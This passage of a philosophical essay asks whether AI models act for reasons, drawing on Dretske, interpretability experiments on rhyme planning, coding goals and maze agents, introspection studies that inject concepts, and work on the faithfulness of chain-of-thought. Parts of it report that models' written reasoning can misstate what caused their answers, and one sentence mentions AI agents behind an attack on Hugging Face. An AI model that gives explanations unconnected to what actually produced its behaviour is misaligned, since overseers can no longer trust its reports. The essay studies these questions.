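3. The connection forms *because* the state indicates monarchs. If the state had indicated beetles, it would not have been active when the bird ate the butterfly, and learning would not have connected it to turning away. The state now has the job of indicating monarchs.
4. The content of the state therefore explains the behaviour. The state makes the bird turn away through its electrical properties, but those properties have this effect because of what the state indicated.

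Once the state has a function, it can perform that function badly. If the bird turns away from a harmless viceroy butterfly, which looks much like a monarch, the bird has misrepresented the butterfly.

Dretske calls the event that sets off a movement its triggering cause, and whatever connected that kind of event to that kind of movement the structuring cause. Content plays no part in triggering a movement, but it can be a structuring cause. This is why he doesn't credit a thermostat with reasons. The metal strip in a thermostat switches on the heating because it indicates the temperature, but only because engineers knew that it did and connected the wires. Dretske treats instinct similarly. A moth dives when it hears a bat because diving saved its ancestors, and nothing that its own states indicated during its life helped to form the connection. For content to explain what an individual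 does, the individual must have learned to do it.

Suppose an exact copy of the bird came into existence by chance. The copy would avoid monarchs too, but it has learned nothing, so on Dretske's account its states have no content. If the two birds behave alike, content may again seem to play no part in explaining what they do. Dretske can reply that their behaviour has different explanations, just as two vending machines might accept the same coin although someone designed one and the other came together by accident. This is a fair answer if we want to explain why the bird is wired as it is, but a less satisfying one if we want to predict what it will do next, because we could learn just as much about that from its present brain without knowing its history.

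### Does training count as learning?

A neural network usually starts with connections of random strength. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce that error. Suppose a state inside a language model tends to be active when the text is in French. A connection from that state to French words reduces the error, so training strengthens it. If the state had been active in German text instead, training would have weakened the connection.

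This looks very much like Dretske's second and third steps. No engineer connected the state to French words, and probably none knew that it existed. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, Butlin is among the philosophers who think training can give internal states their content in this way, as are Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

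The philosopher Iwan Williams explains a complication in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* While a model learns to predict the next token, it assigns probabilities to words that people have already written and writes nothing itself. Training might therefore have selected a state for its usefulness in prediction, with its power to steer the model's own writing only a side effect. Reinforcement learning, in which the model does generate text, meets Dretske's condition more clearly. But even without it, the gap between prediction and writing is narrow, because a model writes by repeatedly making the same kind of prediction and adding a token each time.

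It is harder to say what the states indicate. In a model trained only on text, a state that is active whenever Paris comes up might indicate the city, or only the word "Paris" and the words that usually appear near it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) considers whether a model's states might be arranged in the same way as things in the world, as the layout of a map matches a town. The abstract, on Iwan Williams's PhilPeople page, describes this as a live empirical possibility, but adds that we would have to rule out more deflationary interpretations.

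We also need to know whose purpose the states serve. *Doing without etiological functions* argues that a component's function depends on what people use the whole system for, not on its training history. The ancient Romans made concrete that lasted unusually well in seawater. They didn't know that minerals in it formed tiny plates that resisted cracking, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function, because this gave the builders the durability they wanted. Similarly, if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the function of its components is whatever they contribute to answering them, even if developers trained the chatbot to do something else.

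This proposal suits researchers who want to know whether a model is doing the job we give it. But it makes the content of a machine's states derived, and it brings back the idle-content problem. If a company stopped using a network to block spam and started using it to show students what spam looks like, the functions of its components would change, although every input would still produce the same output. So content of this kind can't explain why the states have their effects, whereas content that comes from training can.

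Designers also influence training, because they choose what counts as an error or earns a reward. But a dog trainer also chooses what to reward, and the dog still sits because the word "sit" has come to indicate a biscuit to it, not because the trainer built the response in directly. On Dretske's account, what matters is how the connection formed, not who planned the training.

### Changing a rhyme in advance

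Researchers can test whether a machine's states guide what it does by altering a state and running the same network again from the same starting point. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Since the model writes one token at a time, it might have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To check, the researchers broke the network's activity down into "features", patterns that people can interpret. A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed it, the model tended to end the line with another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". By adding a feature for "green", they could make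 the model end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme.

The changes in the middle of the line are the most interesting result. The words "like a starving" fit before "rabbit" but not before "habit". So the state affected the earlier words in a way that suits the final word, and it is natural to say the model wrote "like a starving" in order to end with "rabbit".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). To steer a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they calculated the difference between its average activity at the end of lines of each kind, then added that difference at only that point in a new line. Most models produced the new rhyme about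 as often as they normally produced the right one.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words leading up to the rhyme had changed to suit it. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the models to complete what remained, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". The models still supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance. They did so almost as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

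These plans are usually short. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as a plan only if it causes a later word and shapes the text leading up to that word so that the word fits. In the Qwen-3 family of models, they found states for words such as "accountant" that caused the model to write "an" instead of "a". But even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets. Size does seem to help. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared how accurately researchers could predict the rhyme from a model's activity at the line break and at the first word after it. In the Gemma-3 family, predictions from the line break were more accurate by 0.11 in the smallest model and by 0.38 in the largest.

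### Goals and maps inside agents

The goal in a rhyming couplet is a single word, but Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for states that stand for a whole job. They gave a coding model 253 lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any of a set of words are palindromes, and asked it to write code for them in order. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, whose output seemed to encode the next task.

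To find out what this output represented, they inserted it into a separate run of the same model, which had no other information about the tasks, and asked what operation was being performed. When they took the output from three tokens before the relevant code began, the model answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Inserting output from the same point into an unrelated program in another programming language led the model to write code for the original task about 87 per cent of the time.

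The second result bears directly on the idle-content problem. Python and C++ need different symbols to check for palindromes, so the state wasn't setting off a fixed string of symbols. The two outputs do the same job, and we miss this if we describe the state only by its physical form. This is close to List's test for causal control, which is whether an intention would have had the same result if the details had been different.

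The model seems to reread the task list repeatedly and compare it with the code written so far. It doesn't maintain a single representation of the goal from start to finish, as its architecture makes it hard to carry a state forward over many tokens. When Sen Sharma and colleagues made a wider set of 250 attention heads read a different list partway through, the model switched to the task on that list about 94 per cent of the time. They note that some theories require a goal to be a single lasting state, and by that standard the model has none. This seems too strict, since a forgetful cook who rereads the recipe after every step still intends to bake a cake. A more serious limitation is that models of this size don't reliably stick to a goal when they meet an obstacle.

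Other researchers have looked for something like beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes drawn in text. They trained a probe, a much smaller network, to work out from the model's internal activity where the walls, the goal and the agent were. It identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 per cent of the agent's bad moves would have been good ones if the probe's map had been accurate.

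We explain people's mistakes in the same way. A man who walks to a bakery that has closed down is acting sensibly, given what he believes. But overall, the agent's moves fitted the real maze better than they fitted the probe's map, and altering the network changed what the agent did only when every layer was altered at once. The probe may therefore have recovered an imprecise copy of the information that guided the agent.

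In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, tested the same model in a maze with a key and a locked door. They chose a place in the network where a probe could measure how settled the model's decision was, and tried to change its next move from there. A targeted change produced the intended move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than a random change of the same size. Replacing the network's whole state over the last dozen tokens of its reasoning produced the intended move in 20.8 per cent.

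Changing the written reasoning worked much better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched when it had given its original move a probability below 70 per cent, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

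These results don't show that the internal states had no effect, because a different intervention might have worked. But they show that being able to read information from a network is not enough to establish that the information affects what the network does. The wear on a man's shoes may likewise reveal how he walks without causing him to walk that way. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that, in tasks models learn from examples in the prompt, the components that encoded an abstract concept were different from those that drove the behaviour. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers altered what models represented about their opponents in simple repeated games. The models' play moved in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, but the researchers still judged the influence of these states on action to be weak.

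Dretske requires a state to indicate something and to cause behaviour because it indicates that thing. The rhyming and coding experiments provide evidence for both requirements. In the maze, there is good evidence only that the states indicate something.

### Are these states intentions?

Williams asks how closely such states resemble human intentions, and lists five features that philosophers associate with them. Two are matters of range, since people can intend things for the next second or for their retirement, and can intend something as exact as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job. Williams thinks language models do fairly well on both. The other three are more revealing:

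- Directive function: an intention has the job of changing the world to match it. If I believe there is beer in the fridge and there isn't, I should change my belief. If I intend there to be beer in the fridge, I should go and buy some.
- Planning: an intention leads to further intentions about how to carry it out, and rules out others that would get in its way.
- Commitment: an intention settles what to do, and people don't usually reopen the question without a reason. I can want both to have lunch with a friend and to leave town, but I shouldn't intend to do both at once.

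Williams applies these features to the rhyme states in Claude 3.5 Haiku and to "function vectors", which Eric Todd and colleagues had found in other models. If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor" and "big, small", a certain pattern of activity helps the model to follow "up" with "down". When the researchers inserted this pattern into a model whose prompt contained only the word "common", the model produced "rare".

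Both kinds of state appear to direct what the model does, but they can also be active while the model is still reading its prompt and isn't writing anything. The evidence for planning is fairly strong in the rhyming case. A feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for "rabbit" and "habit", much as having a goal makes a person think of ways to reach it.

The comparison with intentions is weakest on commitment. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time, and both influence what the model writes. If we ran the model ten times, it might write "rabbit" seven times and something else the other three. Similarly, someone torn between a holiday in Denmark and one in Thailand doesn't yet intend to go to either. Williams concludes that these states are like our intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ways.

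A model could still commit itself later. Okcu and colleagues found that the agent's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through its written reasoning. They defined the moment of commitment as the point after which the preference didn't change again, so the later stability isn't evidence that the agent resisted changing its mind, though the pattern resembles a person reaching a decision. The added sentences are a better test of that resistance. The agent was harder to sway when it strongly preferred a move, but even then a single unsupported remark usually persuaded it, which suggests a rather weak commitment.

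A lack of commitment wouldn't show that the model has no reasons. Someone who takes a biscuit on impulse may have had no plan, but she took it because she wanted something sweet and saw that it was there. Davidson's account requires a belief and a pro attitude, but not a firm intention beforehand.

### Who supplies the meaning?

The experimenters called one pattern "rabbit" and another "checking for palindromes", and they may have read these meanings into the network. A probe trained to find goals will label something as a goal whatever the network is doing. In the coding experiment, the model itself described the state in words, and another language model judged whether the description was correct. The same method did much worse on simple word tasks outside coding. It named the rule correctly in 36 per cent of cases on average. The figure was above 80 per cent for opposites but below 20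 per cent for translation into Spanish or German.

The choice of criteria can introduce a similar bias. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a "common-sense methodology", in which researchers list what beliefs, desires and intentions typically do and then look for states that do the same. The result depends on what goes on the list. If the list for intentions is short, states that count as intentions will be easy to find.

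Interventions offer some protection against this because they can fail to have the predicted effect. If "rabbit" were an arbitrary label, we would have no reason to expect that suppressing the feature would produce a different rhyme with different words leading up to it. In the maze, the researchers predicted that altering a state would change the agent's move, and it hardly ever did. An office's decision to read a column of numbers as share prices can't be tested this way, because nothing in the program could contradict it.

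But we can't tell from a successful intervention exactly what a state is about. In the rhyming experiment, adding the "green" feature made the model write the word "green", which is what we would expect if the feature were about the word and had nothing to do with the colour.

It may not matter much for those results. A poet who chooses "starving" to prepare for a rhyme has a reason that concerns words, and needn't be thinking about animals. A palindrome check also operates on letters, and the program has those. The case that content explains a model's behaviour is therefore most convincing when the content concerns text, and less so when a model trained only on text recommends a hutch, supposedly because of what rabbits are like.

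Searle could accept all these results. He would say that he could work through the network by hand, as he could Rey's modest mind, without learning what any of its states meant. The experiments can't refute him, because they show only how a state helps produce behaviour, and he denies that this is enough for meaning. But if something more is needed, he has to say what it is, since the rhyme and the words that prepare for it would be the same without it. His answer is that a state has content of its own only if it could become conscious, and changing the rhyme can't test that.

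## Whether acting for a reason requires consciousness or recognising the reason as one

Critics of machine agency often make two demands together. One is Searle's demand that an agent be conscious. The other, the taking condition, is that an agent must treat a consideration as a reason and not merely be moved by it. A hungry baby who reaches for a bottle is conscious, but probably doesn't think of her hunger as counting in favour of reaching. A machine might conceivably weigh the considerations for and against a plan without feeling anything. So an argument for one demand doesn't automatically support the other.

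### Autonomous weapons and the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the taking condition to argue against autonomous weapons, which select their own targets. They begin with human soldiers. Suppose a racist joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but he kills only enemy soldiers whom it is permissible to kill. Something still seems wrong with his actions because of his motive. We would also be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited sociopaths, however accurately they shot. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude that people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons.

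Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine has no reasons, whereas the racist at least has bad ones. If acting for a reason takes a belief and a desire, as Davidson thought, they hold that the machine lacks both. If it takes recognising something as a reason, they hold that a machine cannot do this on either of two well-known accounts. T. M. Scanlon thinks that recognising a reason is basically having a belief-like attitude about what counts as one. Mark Schroeder thinks that considerations bearing on our ends strike us as salient, so that we find ourselves thinking about them when we think about the action. Suppose a soldier holds his fire because there are children in the building. On Scanlon's account he believes that their presence counts against firing, and on Schroeder's the children keep coming to mind as he considers it.

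They don't think this rules out autonomous weapons altogether, since a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do might still be worth using. But their argument depends on the claim that machines can't have these attitudes, which they do little to defend. They say that only a small minority expect anyone to replicate the human mind, and they list Searle among the philosophers whose counterexamples many find conclusive. So even with the taking condition, they need something like the Chinese room to reach their conclusion. Two of them, Jenkins and Purves, soon sounded less certain. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016) suggests that such concerns subside to the extent that robots become robustly intelligent, though we might then be creating beings with moral standing to do our bidding.

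The 2015 paper also doesn't separate the demand for consciousness from the demand that an agent recognise its reason as a reason. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that the paper treats "phenomenal quality", the felt side of experience, as a plausible requirement for moral judgement but doesn't explain why a being without it couldn't make moral judgements.

### The regress

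The taking condition is attractive because it seems to capture the difference between a thermostat and a woman who lights a fire because the room is cold. The obvious suggestion is that the woman makes a judgement which the thermostat doesn't, namely that the cold is a reason to light the fire. But this leads to a regress:

1. The woman lights the fire because the room is cold, so she must judge that the cold is a reason to light it.
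2. This judgement must guide her. If it only set her arm moving, as being startled might, she would be no better off than the thermostat.
3. To be guided by the judgement, she must treat it as a reason too, and this takes a further judgement.
4. The further judgement must also guide her, and so on without end.

Another regress begins with her grounds for the judgement. She presumably thinks the cold is a reason to light a fire because fires warm rooms. If drawing that conclusion involves taking her grounds to support it, she needs a second judgement, which will need grounds of its own. Lewis Carroll found the same difficulty in logic in 1895. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't accept its conclusion without a further premise saying that it follows. When Achilles adds one, the tortoise asks for another, saying that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set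 of premises.

Nobody makes infinitely many judgements before lighting a fire. So either people can act for reasons without taking them as reasons, or taking something as a reason is not a judgement of this kind.

Philosophers who study inference face the same choice. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) compares three theories. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of this. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum allow "bare" inferences, in which one thought leads to another without the thinker taking the first to support the second. Cameron Buckner explains inference by how the thinker categorises the situation, which an animal could do.

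Some philosophers try to keep a weaker form of the taking condition. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, agrees that reasoning involves some appreciation that the conclusion follows, but thinks that beliefs about one's own thoughts explain it poorly. Shea instead proposes an "epistemic feeling", perhaps comparable to the feeling that a name is on the tip of your tongue. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, describes an unreflective kind of taking and applies it to animals as well as people. Either proposal could stop the regress, because a feeling or a disposition can guide us without our first judging that it should.

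### Dogs, toddlers and red lights

We need a weaker condition anyway if we want to say that dogs and small children act for reasons. A dog that hears a tin opening goes to the kitchen for its dinner, but it surely has no opinions about what counts in favour of what. Adults often act without forming such opinions either. A driver who is worrying about her job will brake at a red light without thinking about it, though she could at least tell us afterwards that the light was red, whereas the dog could not tell us what it heard.

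One plausible mark of the weaker kind of taking is that a consideration stops moving the agent once the agent learns that it no longer supports the action. Suppose a woman reaches for her umbrella because it is raining, but puts it back when she finds that it is torn, even though it is raining just as hard. Similarly, a dog that comes for food when it hears a tin being opened will eventually stop coming if the household starts keeping paint in tins, although it still hears them. A thermostat lacks this mark, because it will go on heating a room with all the windows open.

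The model-based robot at the junction passes this test to some extent. It goes left because the charger is there, and when it learns that the charger is off, the charger's location no longer affects its choice. Such a machine might approach the standard Semler sets with the example of Aleks, who can take a quick path home, on which he will injure a bystander, or a slow one, on which he won't. To meet the standard, Aleks must notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick path, and be able to decide differently if the facts are different. On Semler's view, an agent recognises a consideration as a reason when it uses the consideration in this way to evaluate its options.

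Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could say that the robot's arithmetic only resembles recognising a reason. But they would have to say what is missing, and they can't say it is a further judgement without restarting the regress. If they say the robot doesn't feel anything, they are introducing a different requirement from recognising a reason.

### Experience as the source of meaning

Terry Horgan gives consciousness a more basic role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that original intentionality requires states whose felt character is "inherently intentional". If he is right, a machine that felt nothing would have no genuine content, and so nothing to treat as a reason.

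The idea is easiest to understand in perception. When you see a tomato, part of what the experience is like is that something red and round seems to be in front of you. The experience can be right or wrong about this without anyone having to interpret it first. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Uriah Kriegel describes the guiding picture as one in which aboutness begins with a certain kind of experience and is then passed on to other things, which needn't be conscious. On this picture, a road sign can mean "stop" only because some creature once had experiences.

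This would explain what Searle has in English and lacks in Chinese, but it is harder to apply to the beliefs on which people act. A traveller who thinks her train leaves at 5.14 will behave differently from one who thinks it leaves at 5.15, but it isn't obvious that the two thoughts feel different. Bailey and Richards (2013) raise a more general form of this worry. If experience alone fixed what a state was about, experience and content would have to vary together in a particular way, and Bailey and Richards argue that Horgan and his colleagues haven't shown this. They have doubts even about beliefs based on perception, and more about everything else.

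The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stranger case. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer "12", but you experienced yourself as understanding the question to be about 10 and 14. If experience determines what you think about, you were thinking about 10 and 14 and somehow gave the right answer to a different question. It seems at least as natural to say that you understood the question but had an odd experience as you did. Horgan could reply that experience and processing never diverge so completely in practice, but he would still need to explain why we should go by the experience if they did.

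### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, connects feeling with reasons more directly. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without conscious experience. It cries at sad films but feels no sadness. Véliz argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, because nothing would matter to it. She thinks the same is true of algorithms, although they resemble us only in some of the tasks they perform.

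Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason. The robot doesn't want to relieve the person's aching arms and has no idea what aching arms feel like. She argues that a reason is something we care about, and that "entities that do not feel cannot value". Even if we ranked the robot's values by importance, they would be only items on a list. She thinks an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason".

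Some of her evidence concerns the algorithms of the time rather than feeling. She says that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogram it. That was true of a chess program or a system for sorting job applications, but a language model often changes its answer when someone points out a mistake. This doesn't prove that it responds to reasons, since the agent in the maze also gave way to a bare assertion. But we can test how well a model tells good arguments from bad ones without knowing whether it is conscious.

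Véliz's argument about pain is more persuasive. She doubts that a zombie that steps on your foot, and moves off when you say it hurts, has moved for the reason you gave. She accepts that we needn't have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler replies that we can also think about pain from the outside, so a being that had never felt it could know that people in pain want it to stop, and that this counts against causing it. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and it would be odd to say that your pain can't be such a person's reason for getting off your foot. Véliz can answer that they have felt grief or fear, and so know what suffering is. But then direct experience of the pain in question isn't necessary, and it is less clear why someone who understood a great deal about suffering would need to have felt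 any.

Véliz's case is also stronger for moral reasons than for reasons in general. Even if nobody can act out of kindness without feelings, a robot that turns right because the charger is off doesn't have to sympathise with anyone. To show that the robot isn't acting for a reason, Véliz needs the broader claim that nothing can count in favour of anything for a being that doesn't feel. That claim is plausible if valuing something means minding what happens to it, but less so if it means ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking, as the robot does.

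Véliz considers the objection that behaving like a moral agent is enough. Her imagined critic says that, despite the debate about the Chinese room, we seem to have stopped caring whether digital assistants really understand, as long as they do what we ask. Véliz replies that we should care more about moral agency, because if we blame machines, the people who build them will escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say in court, but it isn't evidence about whether machines act for reasons. We can hold a company responsible for its product either way.

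### Unconscious motives and companies

People often act on motives they aren't aware of. For example, a man may keep putting off going to the dentist and blame his workload, while his friends can see that he is afraid. Many of our ordinary beliefs and desires aren't felt either. Semler gives the examples of a woman who packs her passport for Zurich because she believes Switzerland is a country, and a teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard. There needn't be anything it is like to have that belief or desire.

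These cases refute the view that we must feel each reason as we act on it. They don't refute Horgan or Searle, because the man, the traveller and the teacher are all conscious beings. Searle says that an unconscious state must be one that could become conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* explains that, on the theory Horgan defends, some states with content consist of experiences and the rest are related to experiences in some important way. The fear of the dentist could easily be related to experiences in that way. Semler sets out to deny that being an agent requires consciousness at all, but the examples bear only on whether an agent needs it on a particular occasion, which Semler treats as a separate question.

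For the second, Semler relies partly on the fact that the most popular theories of belief don't mention experience. Horgan knows this and thinks those theories are wrong. A better argument is that anyone who thinks acting for a reason requires consciousness needs to explain what consciousness contributes. Daniel Tammet, who can recite thousands of digits of pi, says he sees colours that reveal the next digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that unconscious processes in his brain probably produce both the colour and the digit. The feeling of being pulled by a reason might likewise accompany a decision without helping to produce it.

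Companies are a more direct challenge, because hardly anyone thinks that a company has experiences of its own. One might suspect that a company's reasons are only its directors' reasons, but Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied cases in which the two come apart. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to build a factory. They agree that the company should build it only if demand is rising, the site is safe and the bank will lend. Each director doubts a different one of these claims:

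| | Demand is rising | The site is safe | The bank will lend | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on each claim and build when all three pass, it will build the factory. Its reasons will be that demand is rising, the site is safe and the bank will lend. Yet no director accepts all three claims, and each would have voted against building.

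Semler doesn't rest the case on companies, and admits that they have conscious members. Horgan could say that a company's reasons get their content from the directors' thoughts, as a road sign gets its meaning from ours. But if borrowed content is enough for a company to act for a reason, he has to explain why it isn't enough for a machine. He might say that the directors are part of the company, while the programmers are not part of the machine, but it isn't obvious why that should matter so much. He could also deny that companies literally act for reasons. The example would then have no force against him, but he would have to read a good deal of law and economics as non-literal.

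Even if agency doesn't require consciousness, it doesn't follow that today's machines are agents. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore argue that basic agency doesn't necessarily need consciousness, since bacteria pursue nutrients without it. They still deny that current AI has genuine agency, because they think it works within objectives that people set in advance. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that existing systems lack mental states and therefore don't act intentionally, although future ones might.

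### Do people know their own reasons?

A person who treats something as her reason can usually say what it is. Language models also explain themselves at length, and it would be useful to know whether to believe them. When the METR investigators tried to explain the attack on Hugging Face, they relied partly on what the agents wrote.

If we judge machines by how well people recognise their own reasons, the standard is lower than we might expect. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases often give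 whatever explanation would seem plausible for anyone, without looking inward at all.

The shoppers still had a reason for picking a pair, since the experimenters had asked them to. But the position of the right-hand pair only caused them to pick that one, and they didn't see its position as counting in its favour. So a false explanation doesn't show that someone has no reasons, though it may show that a particular choice had a cause where we expected a reason.

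The written reasoning of language models has similar problems. In an experiment reported by Quanta Magazine (2026), a model trained only on correct records of reasoning still sometimes wrote invalid ones, even when it solved the problem correctly. A 2024 study from New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. This is possible because each extra token gives the network another opportunity to compute, whatever the token is. Pavel Izmailov, who helped to build Anthropic's first reasoning model, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models much incentive to record their reasoning faithfully.

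An invalid inference in a model's written reasoning doesn't prove that no reasoning took place. *How LLMs Might Think* gives the example of a teacher who finds a mistaken inference in a student's homework and doesn't conclude that the student made no inference at all. Written reasoning can also affect what a model does, since adding a sentence to the maze agent's reasoning often changed its move. But we can't assume that a model's explanation reports what caused its behaviour.

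### Planting a thought

To find out whether a model can report its own states, researchers need to know independently what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey did this by planting the states. Lindsey recorded a model's activity as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a similar text without capitals. The resulting pattern represented something like "all caps". Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

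In the all-caps case, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected an injected thought, apparently related to loudness or shouting. It said so immediately, before it had written anything that could have revealed the pattern. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey injected patterns at the best place and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey warns that the ability is highly unreliable and that models may invent the rest of what they say about the experience.

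Another experiment bears more directly on action. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model wasn't relying only on what it had apparently written. In Anscombe's terms, it wasn't just observing from outside, as the detective does.

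It was also wrong, since Lindsey had written the word. The model seems able to check whether an output fits what it was previously disposed to say, but this check can be fooled. Anscombe's shopper doesn't need to check whether he meant to buy butter. His knowledge guides what he puts in the basket, whereas the experiment tests only whether the model recognises an output afterwards.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9 per cent of the time and Llama up to 31.7 per cent, depending on where in the network the researchers injected the concept. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time, and Llama at most 12.9 per cent. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542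 were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete things, whatever the researchers had injected.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but identify what it was in some other way. They tested this by replacing the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the word they were about to inject. At one point in the network, this raised Qwen's rate of correct answers from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. It had much less effect on whether the models detected an injection.

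They also found that injections make models answer yes when they should answer no. At one setting, Qwen agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either claim, so a habit of agreeing does not seem to fully explain its reports. At many other settings, though, the models were just as ready to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected injections best when playing the assistant role they had learned in later training, and they attribute the ability largely to that training.

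Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people notice something going on in their minds and then make up a plausible story about it. The comparison is apt, but planted thoughts are an unusual test. A person who couldn't identify a thought that a surgeon had planted with an electrode might still know why she had gone to the kitchen. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well a model knows the considerations on which it ordinarily acts.

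### When the words match the behaviour

Researchers call a model's explanation "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question, then switches to C when we ask again and add that a professor thinks the answer is C. An explanation that says the model switched because of the professor would match its behaviour, while one that discusses only the chemistry would not.

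*“Reasoning” Models, Philosophy of Inference, and Artificial Epistemic Agency*, the abstract of a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that most work on faithfulness treats it in this behavioural way, as a pattern of inputs and outputs. Philosophers have usually required more than such a pattern, holding that someone who infers a conclusion interprets the evidence in a certain way and draws the conclusion *because* of that interpretation.

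Two models could pass the professor test and still differ in this respect. One treats the professor's opinion as evidence about chemistry. The other has learned to copy any answer the prompt suggests and, separately, to mention whatever the prompt says about professors. Both switch to C and correctly explain why, but in the second model nothing connects the professor's opinion with the truth of the answer. The second model resembles James, who wants to please his mother but goes to church to get out of the rain, except that the model can also truthfully report its equivalent of the rain.

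The ICML abstract warns that philosophers may overintellectualise inference, and the regress gives us good reason to agree. We can test the model without asking whether it judges what the evidence supports. We can tell it that the professor was answering a different question, or teaches medieval history, and see whether it goes back to B. The woman passes the same test when she puts down her torn umbrella. A model could learn to pass many such tests by rote, as Block's table could, so researchers would also have to look inside it for a state that represents how far the professor can be trusted. They would then change that state and see whether the answer changes too. If the answer did change, the model would be treating the professor's opinion as a reason in the undemanding sense that applies to dogs, though Horgan and Véliz would still want to know whether the model felt anything.
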